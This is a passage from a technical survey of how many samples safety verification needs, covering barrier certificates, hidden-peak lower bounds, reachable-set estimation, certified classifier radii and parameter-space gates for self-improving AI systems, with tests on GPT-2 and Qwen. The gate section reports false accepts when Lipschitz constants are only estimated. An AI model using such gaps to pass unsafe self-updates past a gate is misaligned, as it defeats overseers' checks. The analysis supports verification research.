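| Jet engine, n = 2 | 257,149 state pairs, 5,123 s | Every start is safe, confidence 99% | 1,000 trajectories, 367 s | Risk at most 1.492%, confidence 99% |
| Four coordinates | 10¹⁹ state pairs (calculated, not run) | Confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ | 1,000 trajectories | Risk at most 2.039%, confidence 99.999% |

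A confidence of 10⁻³⁰ has no practical value. The scenario method's risk is about twice as high in four dimensions as for the motor, partly because the four-dimensional case uses a much higher confidence.

The two methods give different guarantees, each with confidence 1 − β over the sampled states. The Lipschitz method samples the whole state set and guarantees that the step condition holds at every state, so every trajectory from every initial state is safe up to the time limit. The scenario method samples only initial states and guarantees that a new trajectory from a random initial state satisfies the certificate's conditions with probability at least 1 − ε, so the motor could still fail from one initial state in a hundred. For noisy systems, Salamati and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers every initial state but permits failure from each one, with a probability of up to 20 percent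 in the three-room example.

The sample counts in the table are also in different units, since a state pair is one step and a trajectory is a full run. In the benchmark that Rickard and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, a run has 100 steps, so 1,000 trajectories contain 100,000 state pairs. If the motor's runs were equally long, the Lipschitz method would have needed only about 2.6 times as many simulated steps. However, trajectories are more practical to collect on a physical machine because they start where the machine normally starts, whereas collecting state pairs requires the tester to be able to put the machine into any state, including unsafe ones.

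### What the scenario certificate costs

Bounding the risk alone does not require a certificate. By the one-number test, N = 1,000 safe trajectories bound the risk at 1.1 percent for β = 10⁻⁵. Rickard and colleagues compared this bound with the ones for their certificates at the same N and β.

| System | Risk bound, certificate | Risk bound, direct test | Time, certificate | Time, direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
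| Two coordinates | 0.044 | 0.011 | 7,490 s | 6 s |
| Eight coordinates | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.28 s | 2.3 s |
| Two coordinates, some starts unsafe | 0.387 | 0.038 | 32,360 s | 4.4 s |

The system with eight coordinates was easier than the ones with two. The bound depends on how many trajectories the training had to list or discard, which reflects how hard it is to separate the initial set from the unsafe set. In the last row, about 1.3 percent of fresh trajectories entered the unsafe set. The Lipschitz method can't certify such a system, because no certificate can cover every start. The scenario method still produces a certificate, but its bound of 38.7 percent is about 30 times the measured rate. A designer might still use the certificate as a starting point for building a controller, as Rickard and colleagues plan to do.

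The calculation also uses points beyond the 1,000 trajectories. The network must be at most zero on the whole initial set and positive on the whole unsafe set. Rickard and colleagues enforce these conditions at a dense set of extra points, which they leave out of the sample count because these points require no runs of the system. The risk bound assumes that the conditions also hold between those points. The number of points in a dense grid grows exponentially with the dimension, so the computation can too. A tester could instead check the conditions by analyzing the network directly, since its weights are known.

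In continuous time the scenario method does use Lipschitz constants, but only to fill gaps in time. Suppose the recorded moments are at most t apart and the state moves at a speed of at most M. Between two recorded moments the state moves by at most Mt. The rate at which B changes along the trajectory then differs from its recorded average by at most

Mt · (M_B · L + M · L_B),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the system's equations, M_B is the steepest slope of B, and L_B is the Lipschitz constant of that slope. Rickard and colleagues tighten the step condition by this amount. Time has one dimension however many coordinates the state has, so halving the correction takes only twice as many recorded moments per trajectory.

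### Attempts to reduce the count and keep the worst-case guarantee

A tester who needs safety from every initial state can try to use fewer samples by sampling densely only where the margin is small. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* does this for a function h that is at most zero on a set of safe states. To prove that the system never leaves this set, one must show that h never rises above zero. Deep inside the set, h is far below zero and has plenty of room to rise in one step.

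The calculation uses two rates, a < a′. At every tested state x, the tester checks that

h(next state) ≤ (1 − a) · h(x) − s,

where s is a small positive number. The tester wants to conclude that h(next state) ≤ (1 − a′) · h(x) at every state in the set. Since h is negative inside the set, the first condition is stricter than the second by s + (a′ − a) · |h(x)|. This difference is the margin, and it grows with depth. Tested states may therefore be as far apart as

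(s + (a′ − a) · |h|) / (L_h · (L_f + 1 − a′))

allows, where L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and of the system's step. This is the largest permitted distance from any state to the nearest tested one.

The worked example has two state coordinates, with a = 0.2, a′ = 0.4, s = 0.01, L_h = 1.6854 and L_f = 1.4325. The permitted distance is about 0.0034 near the boundary and about 0.06 near the deepest point, where h is close to −1. Dividing the set into 32 nested layers, each with its own spacing, reduced the number of samples from 2,788,210 to 273,676. With a′ = 0.8 and 11 layers, the number fell from 2,064,837 to 111,581.

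Layering allows wider spacing between samples in most of the set, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with dimension, as acknowledged in the paper. The outermost layer still needs the finest spacing, and it follows a surface with n − 1 dimensions.

Aminzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2024), in *A Physics-Informed Scenario Approach with Data Mitigation for Safety Verification*, use an approximate physical model to decide which samples to keep. They collect one-step data on a uniform grid, keep only the states where the model's prediction is close to the observed next state, and fit the barrier certificate to those. This reduced the number of samples from 810,000 to 407,911 for a two-dimensional jet engine model, and also removed about half the samples in two one-dimensional examples.

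Thinning the grid makes the optimization problem smaller, but the number of runs is still 810,000 because the tester must run a step before comparing it with the prediction. Aminzadeh and colleagues point out that the physical model plays no part in the final safety conditions. Their proof uses only the largest distance from any state to the nearest retained sample, and thinning the grid increased this distance from 0.0007 to 0.0056. A uniform grid of 114 × 114 = 12,996 states also has a largest distance of 0.0056, so for a given L it would give the same Lipschitz correction with about 3 percent as many samples as were retained, and the tester could choose it before running anything. Aminzadeh and colleagues state that their sample count still grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates, and adding one coordinate would more than undo a halving of the samples.

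For learned Lyapunov functions, which prove stability by decreasing along every trajectory, a rate from 2026 is N^(−1/(n+2)), slightly worse than N^(−1/n), where N is the number of samples and n is the dimension. Halving an error that shrinks at this rate takes 2ⁿ⁺² times as many samples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and 2,048 in nine.

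## Why the exponential cost cannot be avoided in general

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suspected that the exponential growth in the number of tests was unavoidable. A short argument proves this for a verifier who knows only a Lipschitz bound, even one who chooses tests at random or based on earlier results.

### A peak that the tests miss

Suppose the input space is the unit cube, the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any coordinate, and the verifier is given that f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The system under test has f(x) = −m for every input, so it is safe everywhere with margin m.

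Let k be the largest whole number below L/(2m), and cut each side of the cube into k equal parts. This gives kⁿ cells, each of which is a ball of radius r = 1/(2k) around its center c. Now take a second system, whose function f₁ equals −m outside one of these cells. Inside the cell,

f₁(x) = −m + L · (r − ‖x − c‖).

This function rises with slope L from −m at the edge of the cell to Lr − m at its center. Because k is below L/(2m), Lr is larger than m, so f₁ is positive at the center and the second system is unsafe. The Lipschitz constant of f₁ is L, so the verifier cannot rule out the second system from what it knows.

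If the verifier runs fewer than kⁿ tests on the safe system, at least one cell has no test inside it. If the unsafe system's peak is in that cell, every test returns −m for both systems, so a verifier that certifies the safe system will also certify the unsafe one.

With L = 1 and m = 0.05, k is 9, so in nine dimensions the verifier needs at least 9⁹ = 387,420,489 tests. The grid used 10⁹, and a volume argument shows that no smaller set of tests is enough. Each test certifies a cube with sides of 2m/L = 0.1, and fewer than 10⁹ such cubes cannot fill the unit cube. The function −m + L · (distance to the nearest test) equals −m at every test but is positive at any point the cubes leave uncovered. Krieg and Ullrich (2026) call functions like this *fooling functions* in *Approximation of Functions*.

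The peak in the 9⁹ example exceeds the safety limit by only 0.0056, which might be too small a violation to matter. Higher peaks need larger cells, so fewer cells fit in the domain, but their number still grows exponentially with dimension. A peak that exceeds the limit by 0.05 could be in any of 5ⁿ cells, which is about 2 million in nine dimensions and 10¹⁴ in twenty.

This argument is consistent with the scenario approach. The unsafe part of the smaller peak fills about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the nine-dimensional cube, so a guarantee that 99.9 percent of inputs are safe holds for both systems.

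Results of this kind belong to *information-based complexity*, which studies how many measurements a numerical problem requires. *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (2014) names a 1971 paper by Maung Zho Newn and Sharygin as possibly the first proof of exponential growth for Lipschitz functions.

### Choosing tests in light of earlier results

Concentrating tests on regions where earlier results look suspicious does not reduce the number of tests needed in the worst case. On the safe system, every test returns −m, so even an adaptive verifier follows a fixed sequence of tests. If that sequence has fewer than kⁿ tests, it misses a cell. With a peak in that cell, the first test still returns −m, so the verifier makes the same second test, and likewise for the rest of the sequence. It therefore gets the same results as on the safe system. *Global optimization of Lipschitz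 functions* (2017) uses this argument for optimization methods, by running the method on a constant function and then placing a peak in a cell that it never visited.

Adaptive tests do help in other problems. Krieg and Ullrich give the example of finding where an increasing function on the interval from 0 to 1 crosses zero. Ten tests fixed in advance can locate the crossing to within 0.045, while ten chosen by bisection locate it to within 0.0005. Each bisection result rules out half the remaining interval because the function is increasing. For a general Lipschitz function, a result of −m rules out unsafe inputs only within m/L of the test.

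Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, calculate how much an adaptive method can save on each particular function. The method has to find an input whose value is within δ of the maximum and prove that it is. For a constant function, one test finds such an input, but the proof takes about (L/δ)ⁿ tests. In general, apart from a logarithm and factors that do not depend on δ, the best possible number of tests is

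∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + δ)ⁿ.

Inputs where f is far below its maximum add little to this integral, so an adaptive method can test them sparsely, much like the layered sampling for barrier functions. If f has a single highest point and decreases at a constant rate away from it, the integral grows only like ln(1/δ).

The lower bound holds even for a method that knows f in advance, because the method's proof must be valid for every function that has the same Lipschitz bound and fits the test results. The lower bound requires the known bound L to be larger than the true Lipschitz constant of f. When the two are equal, as few as two tests can be enough. For the function L‖x‖ on a ball of radius 1 in two or more dimensions, a test at the center returns 0, so no value can exceed L. A second test on the surface returns L, which proves that the maximum is L.

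### Choosing tests at random

A randomized verifier is harder to fool, since it has some chance of hitting any given peak. Suppose it runs N tests on the safe system, and let K = kⁿ be the number of cells. The tests visit at most N cells, so at least one cell has a probability of no more than N/K of receiving a test. Put the peak in that cell. If the verifier certifies the safe system with probability at least 1 − α, it certifies the unsafe one with probability at least 1 − α − N/K. To keep this below β, it needs

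N ≥ (1 − α − β) · K.

With α = β = 0.01, this is 98 percent of K, or about 380 million tests in nine dimensions. Krieg and Ullrich credit the general technique to Bakhvalov (1959) and Yao (1977), who considered the best fixed method on a randomly chosen function instead of a random method on its worst function.

In Lyu's count, the number of independent uniform tests needed to fill every cell exceeded the number of cells by a logarithmic factor. *Recovery of Sobolev functions restricted to iid sampling* (2021) shows that such a factor is unavoidable when a method must use independent draws to recover a whole function to the best possible accuracy at every input.

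Randomness helps much more with estimating averages. Krieg and Ullrich prove that any fixed set of tests needs at least (1/(8δ))ⁿ points to estimate the average of every function with L = 1 to within δ. For δ = 0.0125, this is 10ⁿ. If the function's values lie between −1 and 1, the mean of 6,400 random tests has a typical error of at most 0.0125 in any dimension. A violation probability is also an average, of a quantity that is 1 at unsafe inputs and 0 elsewhere, so random sampling can estimate it without exponentially many tests. This argument does not apply to the maximum of f, because the maximum is not an average.

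### Derivatives and smoother functions

The number of tests needed can also be exponential when each test returns more information. In *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (2020), each test returns the function's value and all its first and second derivatives. Some functions with L = 1 and gradients with a Lipschitz constant of 8 still require at least 2ⁿ tests to find a point close to the minimum. These functions are flat outside the hidden dip, so the derivatives there are zero and do not help locate it.

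Limits on higher derivatives rule out narrow peaks, but the number of tests can still grow exponentially with the dimension n, even for extremely smooth functions. Krieg and Ullrich describe a result by Novak and Woźniakowski (2009) for functions whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size. Recovering such a function with an error below 1 takes at least 2^(n/2) tests when n is even. The proof uses weighted sums of products, with one product for each possible selection of the terms (x₁ + x₂), (x₃ + x₄) and so on, so there are 2^(n/2) weights to choose. With fewer tests than weights, some nonzero sum is zero at every test, and it can be scaled to reach 1 somewhere else. When m is below 1/2, adding a scaled copy of this sum to the constant −m gives a function that equals −m at every test but is unsafe at some other input.

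This lower bound is only 32 tests for n = 10, so smoothness could still greatly reduce the number of tests needed in moderate dimensions. For n = 100, the bound is about 10¹⁵ tests.

### Recovering the set of reachable states

Liu and colleagues prove a related result for systems governed by ẋ = F(x). A tester draws starting states independently from an initial set, observes the state each one reaches at time T, and estimates the set of all possible end states. The estimate has error at most r if every possible end state is within r of the estimate and every point of the estimate is within r of a possible end state.

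They make three main assumptions:

- F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Here L limits how much the velocity of the state can differ between nearby states.
- The initial set has no thin parts, so every point in it belongs to a ball of some fixed radius that fits inside the set.
- The sampling density is at least ρ times the uniform density throughout the initial set.

The last assumption matters in practice. In one of their two-dimensional tests, a million uniform samples gave an average error of 0.007. The same estimator had an error of 0.18 when the density fell to zero at the edge in proportion to the fourth power of the distance from it.

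The horizon T matters because runs can spread apart. Two runs that start a distance s apart are at most e^(LT) · s apart at time T. To land within r of a particular end state, it is therefore enough to start within e^(−LT) · r of the state that leads there. A random start does so with a probability of at least ρ · (e^(−LT) · r/(2R))ⁿ, where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. From this, Liu and colleagues derive a sufficient number of samples:

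N ≥ (1/ρ) · (4e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ · (n · ln(8e^(LT)R/r) + ln(1/β)).

With confidence 1 − β, every possible end state is then within r of a sampled one. Whether the estimate extends too far beyond the true set depends on how the tester builds it from the samples.

Their lower bound applies to every estimator that uses only independent end states. For sufficiently small r, each such estimator has an error above r with probability greater than β on at least one system if

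N < ½ · (e^(LT)R/(2r))ⁿ · ln(1/(2β)).

For R = 1, r = 0.1, LT = 1 and β = 0.01, this is about 67,000 samples in four dimensions and 2.3 billion in eight. Increasing LT from 1 to 2 multiplies these numbers by about 55 and 2,981 respectively. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with 1/r and T, up to logarithmic factors, but differ by a factor of at least 2 · 8ⁿ, which is 8,192 in four dimensions.

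The proof compares two systems with the same equation, F(x) = Lx, which expands every distance by a factor of e^(LT) by time T. Their initial sets are balls of equal size, each with a small hole in a different place. By time T, the holes have grown to a radius of slightly more than 2r, so no estimate can be within r of both sets of end states. A sample from one system distinguishes it from the other only if it starts where the other system has its hole. If the unsafe states lie in one of the holes at time T, one system is safe and the other is not.

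The lower bound does not apply to a tester who knows the initial set, because that tester could tell these two systems apart without any samples. The factor e^(nLT) is also a worst case, since F(x) = Lx expands equally in every direction. Liu and colleagues point out that a system whose volume grows less should need fewer samples. In their simulated robot arm, a tracking controller limited the expansion, and the error grew only slowly with T.

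### The robot-arm experiment

Liu and colleagues simulated arms with two, three and four links. Each link has an angle and a velocity, so the states have four, six and eight coordinates. They let every coordinate of the starting state vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, ran the arm for one second, and used the convex hull of the end states as the estimate.

They compared uniform sampling with adversarial sampling. Adversarial sampling moves each starting state in the direction that pushes its end state away from the center of the end states already found, then runs the arm again. In the table, a slope of −0.28 means the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.28). The numbers of runs needed to halve the error are calculated from the slopes.

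| State coordinates | Slope, uniform | Increase in runs to halve the error | Slope, adversarial | Increase in runs to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.28 | 12 times | −0.35 | 7 times |
| 6 | −0.21 | 27 times | −0.27 | 13 times |
| 8 | −0.17 | 65 times | −0.22 | 23 times |

The error shrank somewhat faster than the worst-case rate of N^(−1/n), at which halving the error would take 16, 64 and 256 times as many runs for n = 4, 6 and 8. But for both methods, it shrank more slowly in higher dimensions. At 3,000 runs, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39 percent for the two-link arm and 31 percent for the four-link arm. Liu and colleagues describe this as an improvement in constants, but the error also fell faster with adversarial sampling as runs were added, which suggests that the advantage grew with the number of runs over the range they tested.

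Their lower bound assumes independent samples, so it does not cover adversarial sampling, where each new starting state depends on earlier results. For adaptive estimates of reachable sets, they have only experimental evidence that the number of samples needed keeps growing with dimension. The hidden-peak argument does cover adaptive tests, but it allows f to be any Lipschitz function, including ones that no system of this kind would produce.

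### Premises that more structure can replace

The hidden-peak bound applies only when f could be any function with Lipschitz constant L. Krieg and Ullrich list several narrower classes that avoid exponential growth, including sums of functions that each depend on only a few coordinates. Suppose a verifier knows that f is a sum of nine functions of one coordinate each. It can start from one grid point, vary one coordinate at a time, and use the results of 82 tests to calculate the values at all 10⁹ points of the earlier grid. If all these values are at most −0.05, the whole cube is safe.

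The bound also assumes that the input set extends in all n dimensions, since otherwise it would not contain kⁿ separate cells. If the possible inputs lie on a smooth curve through the cube, the number of places where a peak could go undetected is proportional to the length of the curve times L/m, regardless of n. The lower bound for reachable sets likewise requires an initial set with positive n-dimensional volume.

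The hidden-peak bound applies to claims about every input, and the reachable-set bound applies when accuracy is required at every end state. A verifier who is allowed to leave out a small fraction of inputs does not have to find the peak.

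## When one verified point or a low-dimensional input set removes the dimension

A peak can go undetected only if the input set has room for many separate cells. The set lacks that room when a tester asks only about inputs close to a tested one, or when the possible inputs form a low-dimensional set. In both cases, a certified Lipschitz bound gives a worst-case guarantee without exponentially many tests. The dimension can still matter, because L and the length of a typical change often grow with it.

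### The safe ball around one tested input

As in the grid argument, a test at x₀ with margin m certifies every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ m/L, because f can rise by at most m over that distance. One test is therefore enough to certify the whole ball in any dimension n.

The grid needs exponentially many tests only because its balls have to cover the whole input set. A single ball is enough for questions about small changes to a known case, such as noise added to a photograph or a small update to a working controller.

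The dimension can still enter through the norm. Noise that moves every coordinate by 0.01 has a Euclidean length of 0.01 · √n, so a Euclidean ball of radius 0.05 contains it for n = 9 but not for n = 10,000.

### Certified radii for classifiers

A neural network classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Its margin M is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, with Euclidean distances for both inputs and scores. If the input moves by a distance s, the list of scores moves by at most L · s. The gap closes fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, L · s/√2 each, which reduces the gap by √2 · L · s. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

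s < M/(√2 · L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks built to have a known L and gives this radius, along with versions for other norms. In the largest-coordinate norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2 because both scores can change by the full L · s.

They compare two classifiers on the same small color photograph. A standard network has a margin of 10.2, but its prediction changes within a distance of about 0.07, so its L must be at least about 100. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24. The photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If these range from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.24 spread evenly over all of them alters each by about 0.004, or roughly one of the 256 brightness levels in a digital image.

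Once L is known, computing the radius takes one evaluation of the network, but the margin has to come from training. According to Brau and colleagues, doubling the training data on the same collection of photographs raises the share of images with a correct and certified prediction by about 5 percent.

The radius guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so if the network misclassifies the original photograph, it also misclassifies every photograph in the ball. A tester can draw fresh test images to estimate how often predictions are both correct and certified. With 10,000 independent images, the measured share is within 2.7 percentage points of the true one at β = 10⁻⁶, whatever the number of pixels. This guarantee is probabilistic over photographs, but for each certified photograph it covers every change within the radius.

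Underestimating L makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray audited the code of one published certifier. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but an even larger share of the digits had adversarial examples (small changes that fool the classifier) within that radius.

### Accepting updates to a controller

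The same rule works when the controller itself changes. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The uncertain input is now the list of parameters, so n is the number of parameters.

The gate starts from a controller θ₀ that has completed a set of test tasks, each with a starting point and a target. The margin m is the smallest distance between the trajectory and any obstacle across these runs. L bounds how far a trajectory can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts a new controller θ if ‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L. The new trajectory on each test task then stays less than m from the old one, so it cannot reach an obstacle. Checking a new controller requires only computing ‖θ − θ₀‖, with no new simulation.

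*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests the rule on a simulated robot that moves in a plane with three round obstacles. The controller is a recurrent neural network with 240 parameters. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the radius is 0.0073. All 200 random changes inside the ball were safe, and the gate then accepted all 500 proposed updates with no false accepts. Tests of other controllers, with up to 17,408 parameters, found no unsafe controllers inside the ball at any size.

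These tests provide much weaker evidence than a proof. By the one-number test, 200 safe draws give 99 percent confidence that at most 2.3 percent of the controllers in the ball are unsafe. The L of 44.57 was also an estimate, two and a half times the steepest slope found in 300 trial changes. Proved bounds for controllers of the same size were 112 and 141, and either would reduce the radius to less than 0.003. The 500 updates were typically about 0.005 long, so a gate with a proved L would have rejected most of them.

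### How the radius shrinks as the controller grows

m/L does not contain n, but L can depend on n. The table shows four of the seven controller sizes that Scrivens tested. The last column is the proved radius divided by √n. A random change with standard deviation σ in every parameter has a length of about σ√n, so this column gives the largest σ at which a typical random change still fits in the ball.

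| Parameters | Margin | Estimated L | Proved L | Proved radius | Largest σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0090 | 0.00098 |
| 768 | 0.477 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 0.00085 | 0.000031 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.00017 | 0.0000033 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.00003 | 0.00000024 |

The largest controller has 207 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its largest σ is lower by a factor of about 4,200. The growth of L accounts for a factor of 122, the longer random changes for 14, and the smaller margin for 2.4. Scrivens reports a much slower decline, close to 1/√n, but calculates it from the estimated L.

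The estimated L hardly changes as the network grows, which could mean that the proofs get looser for larger networks. The estimates could also be missing the steepest directions, since they come from 200 random changes and 20 changes along single parameters. A random direction in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction. If a trajectory were sensitive to just one combination of 17,408 parameters, a typical random change would give a slope estimate about 130 times too low.

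L can stay constant as the number of parameters grows. Scrivens lists an L of 45.7 for networks without recurrence at every size from 130 to 4,610 parameters. Over that range, √n alone still reduces the permitted σ by a factor of 6.

The gate is very strict because it permits only small changes. For the controller with 240 parameters, about 19 percent of random changes with σ = 0.01 are safe, but the gate rejects practically all of these changes because their typical length is 0.155, or 21 times the estimated radius. The successful run used σ = 0.00033.

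### The tasks and the next ball

The margin comes from a finite set of tasks, 100 for the 240-parameter controller and 50 for the comparison across sizes. Scrivens limits the guarantee to those tasks, so a controller inside the ball could still hit an obstacle on another task.

If the 100 tasks are independent random draws, a scenario bound can extend the guarantee to most other tasks. The starting controller was the best of 5,000 candidates, so the tester has to divide β by 5,000. With 99 percent confidence, the controller then has a margin of at least m on all but about 12 percent of tasks. If L is also valid for new tasks, every controller in the ball is safe on the tasks where the starting controller has that margin. To cover every task, the tester would need a grid over starting points and targets, which has four dimensions regardless of how many parameters the controller has.

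When updates reach the edge of the ball, the tester can simulate the tasks again, measure a new margin and draw a new ball. Scrivens did this ten times for a simulated two-joint arm with 496 parameters, and the parameters ended up about 17 times the first radius away from their starting values. In a version with obstacles, the optimizer moved the arm closer and closer to them, so in a typical run the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005. One of the five runs produced 6 false accepts in 400 checks. These errors do not contradict the theorem, because all the balls used an estimated L.

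The tests on language models also relied on estimates. For GPT-2, with 147,456 trainable parameters, Scrivens defined a safe model as one whose prediction error stayed below a threshold. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, about 1.26 million of them trainable, Scrivens used ten adversarial prompts as the safety test. The gate accepted 158 of 200 training steps without rerunning the prompts. It reran them for the other 42 steps, all of which passed. With 50 prompts, 20 of 49 reruns failed, and so did the final model. The reported margins of 1.0 and 0.98 look like the share of prompts passed. Such a share changes in jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the argument for the ball does not apply to it.

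### Inputs that fill a low-dimensional set

A tester who needs more than one ball has to cover only the inputs that can occur. Suppose all nine coordinates are always equal, so the inputs lie on the main diagonal of the unit cube. With L = 1 and m = 0.05 in the largest-coordinate norm, 10 tests along the diagonal are enough, compared with 10⁹ for the whole cube. If the inputs fill a smooth k-dimensional surface, the number of tests grows like (L/m)ᵏ. The same exponent applies to random sampling, because a random input lands in a given ball of radius r with probability of order rᵏ.

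Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use this to design a filter that detects cyberattacks on a two-area power network. The filter reads the network's measurements and produces a signal that should be large during an attack and small during ordinary changes in electricity demand. Each scenario is a possible change in demand as a function of time over four seconds, so the input space has infinitely many dimensions. No finite number of balls of a given small radius can cover all such functions, even if the size of the functions is limited.

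However, they consider only functions that depend on a single number α between 0 and 1. Each is a sum of a constant and 30 cosine waves, and α determines the size of every term by blending two fixed patterns. The functions therefore form a straight segment in the space of all functions. With α uniform, they take

g(r) = 0.142r

as the minimum probability of a ball of radius r. The exponent of r is 1, so the cost is that of a one-dimensional input.

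With L = 0.02, the gap is 0.02 · ε/0.142, or about 0.14ε, so keeping it to at most 0.0005 requires ε = 0.00357. The filter has 55 coefficients to fit. One constraint is not convex, so the paper splits the problem into five convex ones and uses β = 0.01/5 for each. The exact scenario condition then requires 22,618 scenarios. The alarm threshold is set 0.0005 above the largest signal energy in the scenarios, so with 99 percent confidence, no change in demand from this family can set off a false alarm.

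The factor 0.142 is correct for a ball in the middle of the segment, but a ball around either end contains half as much probability, about 0.071r, so the required number of scenarios is roughly twice as large. The exponent is still 1, so halving the gap takes about twice as many scenarios. If all 31 terms varied independently, it would take 2³¹ (about two billion) times as many.

The guarantee depends on demand following this family of patterns. If real changes can differ from the nearest member by up to s, the designer can add L · s to the threshold, provided L is also valid off the segment. For s = 0.025, this adds another 0.0005.

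In this example the engineers chose the family, so they know its dimension. With recorded inputs, a tester can estimate the dimension by counting how many samples lie within r and within 2r of a given sample. On a k-dimensional set, the second count is about 2ᵏ times the first. But this estimate only describes the recorded inputs, and a rare disturbance may add a direction that no sample contains.

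### Functions that vary in one direction

The inputs may fill all n dimensions while f depends on only a few of them. If a tester knows that f depends on three of nine coordinates, a grid over those three is enough. f may also depend only on a single weighted sum of the coordinates. Such a function, called a *ridge function*, has the form f(x) = p(a · x), where a is a vector of length 1 and p is a function of one number. Let the inputs fill the Euclidean ball of radius 1, with L = 1 and m = 0.05. A tester who knows a can certify the whole ball with 20 tests along a, in any dimension.

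Without knowing a, the tester may again need exponentially many tests. Mayer, Ullrich and Vybíral (2013), in *Entropy and sampling numbers of classes of ridge functions*, prove that recovering such functions from their values is then essentially as hard as recovering general Lipschitz functions. This is surprising because, by a standard measure, the class is only about as large as the class of Lipschitz functions of one variable.

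The hidden-peak argument explains the difficulty. Suppose p equals −m until a · x is close to 1 and then rises with slope L. The function is unsafe only near the point a on the surface of the ball, and a test detects the rise only if it falls in a small cap around a. For L = 1 and m = 0.05, covering every possible direction takes at least 2 · 3.2ⁿ⁻¹ caps, one per test, which is about 22,000 tests in nine dimensions and 8 billion in twenty.

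Mayer and colleagues show that the number of tests drops to roughly that of a one-dimensional problem if p is smooth enough and its slope at the center of the ball has a known positive lower bound. A tester can then find the direction a with n + 1 tests, one at the center and one a small step away along each coordinate, because the differences from the center value are proportional to the entries of a. In nine dimensions, the total is about 30 tests, plus some allowance for error in the direction.

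The tester can measure the slope at the center directly. Tests away from the line can disprove the ridge form, but no finite number of them can prove it, so the tester has to derive it from the system's equations or code.

### Networks of small subsystems

Many large systems consist of small parts that influence one another, such as rooms in a building or vehicles in traffic. A tester can fit a certificate to each part and then check that the certificates are compatible. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei, 2025) does this for networks with no upper limit on the number of parts. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of one part, not with that of the whole network.

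When a system is tested one component at a time, the dimension that matters includes both the component's own state and the influence of its neighbors. For example, suppose each of nine rooms is described by its temperature and one number that summarizes the heat from adjacent rooms. With ten grid values per coordinate, each room takes 100 tests and all nine take 900, compared with 10⁹ for the nine temperatures together. But if every room responds separately to each of the other eight, a single room has nine coordinates and already needs 10⁹ tests, so testing the rooms separately saves nothing.

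Data-driven methods for stability have the same pattern. *From Dissipativity Property to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks* (2025) shows that the amount of data grows linearly with the number of subsystems when the tester treats them separately, but exponentially when the tester treats the network as a whole. In *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), the exponent is twice the dimension of a subsystem's state and coupling inputs, because the certificate compares pairs of trajectories. For the rooms, this would mean 10⁴ tests each instead of 100.

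A system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. Zaker and colleagues describe a chain in which each part is stable on its own but responds to the previous part with a gain of 2. A constant input of 1 drives the first part to 1, the second to 2 and the tenth to 512. In an infinite chain, these values grow without bound.

To control the coupling, they fit a *storage certificate* Bᵢ to each part. It is never negative, and it is low in the part's initial states and high in its unsafe ones. At every step it must satisfy

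Bᵢ(next state) ≤ λᵢ · Bᵢ(state) + sᵢ + cᵢ,

where λᵢ is between 0 and 1, cᵢ is a constant, and sᵢ is a quadratic function of the part's state and its neighbors' influence. In a finite network, the tester can add these inequalities. If the sᵢ add up to at most zero in every state of the network, the coupling cannot raise the total, and the sum of the Bᵢ satisfies the step condition for a barrier certificate.

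When the tester knows how the subsystems connect, checking the sum of the sᵢ is a matrix calculation that needs no samples. When the connections are unknown, Zaker and colleagues replace this calculation with a condition that the tester can check from data. They still require a Lipschitz bound for the subsystems, the number of coupling inputs for each one, and measurements of those inputs during data collection.

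The definition of an unsafe network also matters. Zaker and colleagues define the network's unsafe set, like its state set, as the product of the sets for each part, so a network state is unsafe only when every part is unsafe. If one overheated room already counts as a failure, a certificate that sums the Bᵢ must be higher when any single room is in its unsafe set than when all the rooms are in their initial sets. This condition is harder to meet as the number of rooms grows, even though the number of tests per room stays the same.

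## When inputs are random, a Lipschitz bound controls rare failures in any dimension

A tester who knows the input distribution can avoid needing exponentially many tests, even when the inputs fill all n dimensions and f depends on every coordinate. Under some distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost always close to its mean. If the mean is far enough below zero, failures must be very rare, and a hundred tests can be enough to show this. The guarantee is still probabilistic, so this method can replace the scenario approach but not a grid.

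### The Gaussian concentration inequality

Suppose the n coordinates of x are independent standard normal numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f in the Euclidean norm, and write E[f] for the mean of f over random inputs. Then for every t > 0,

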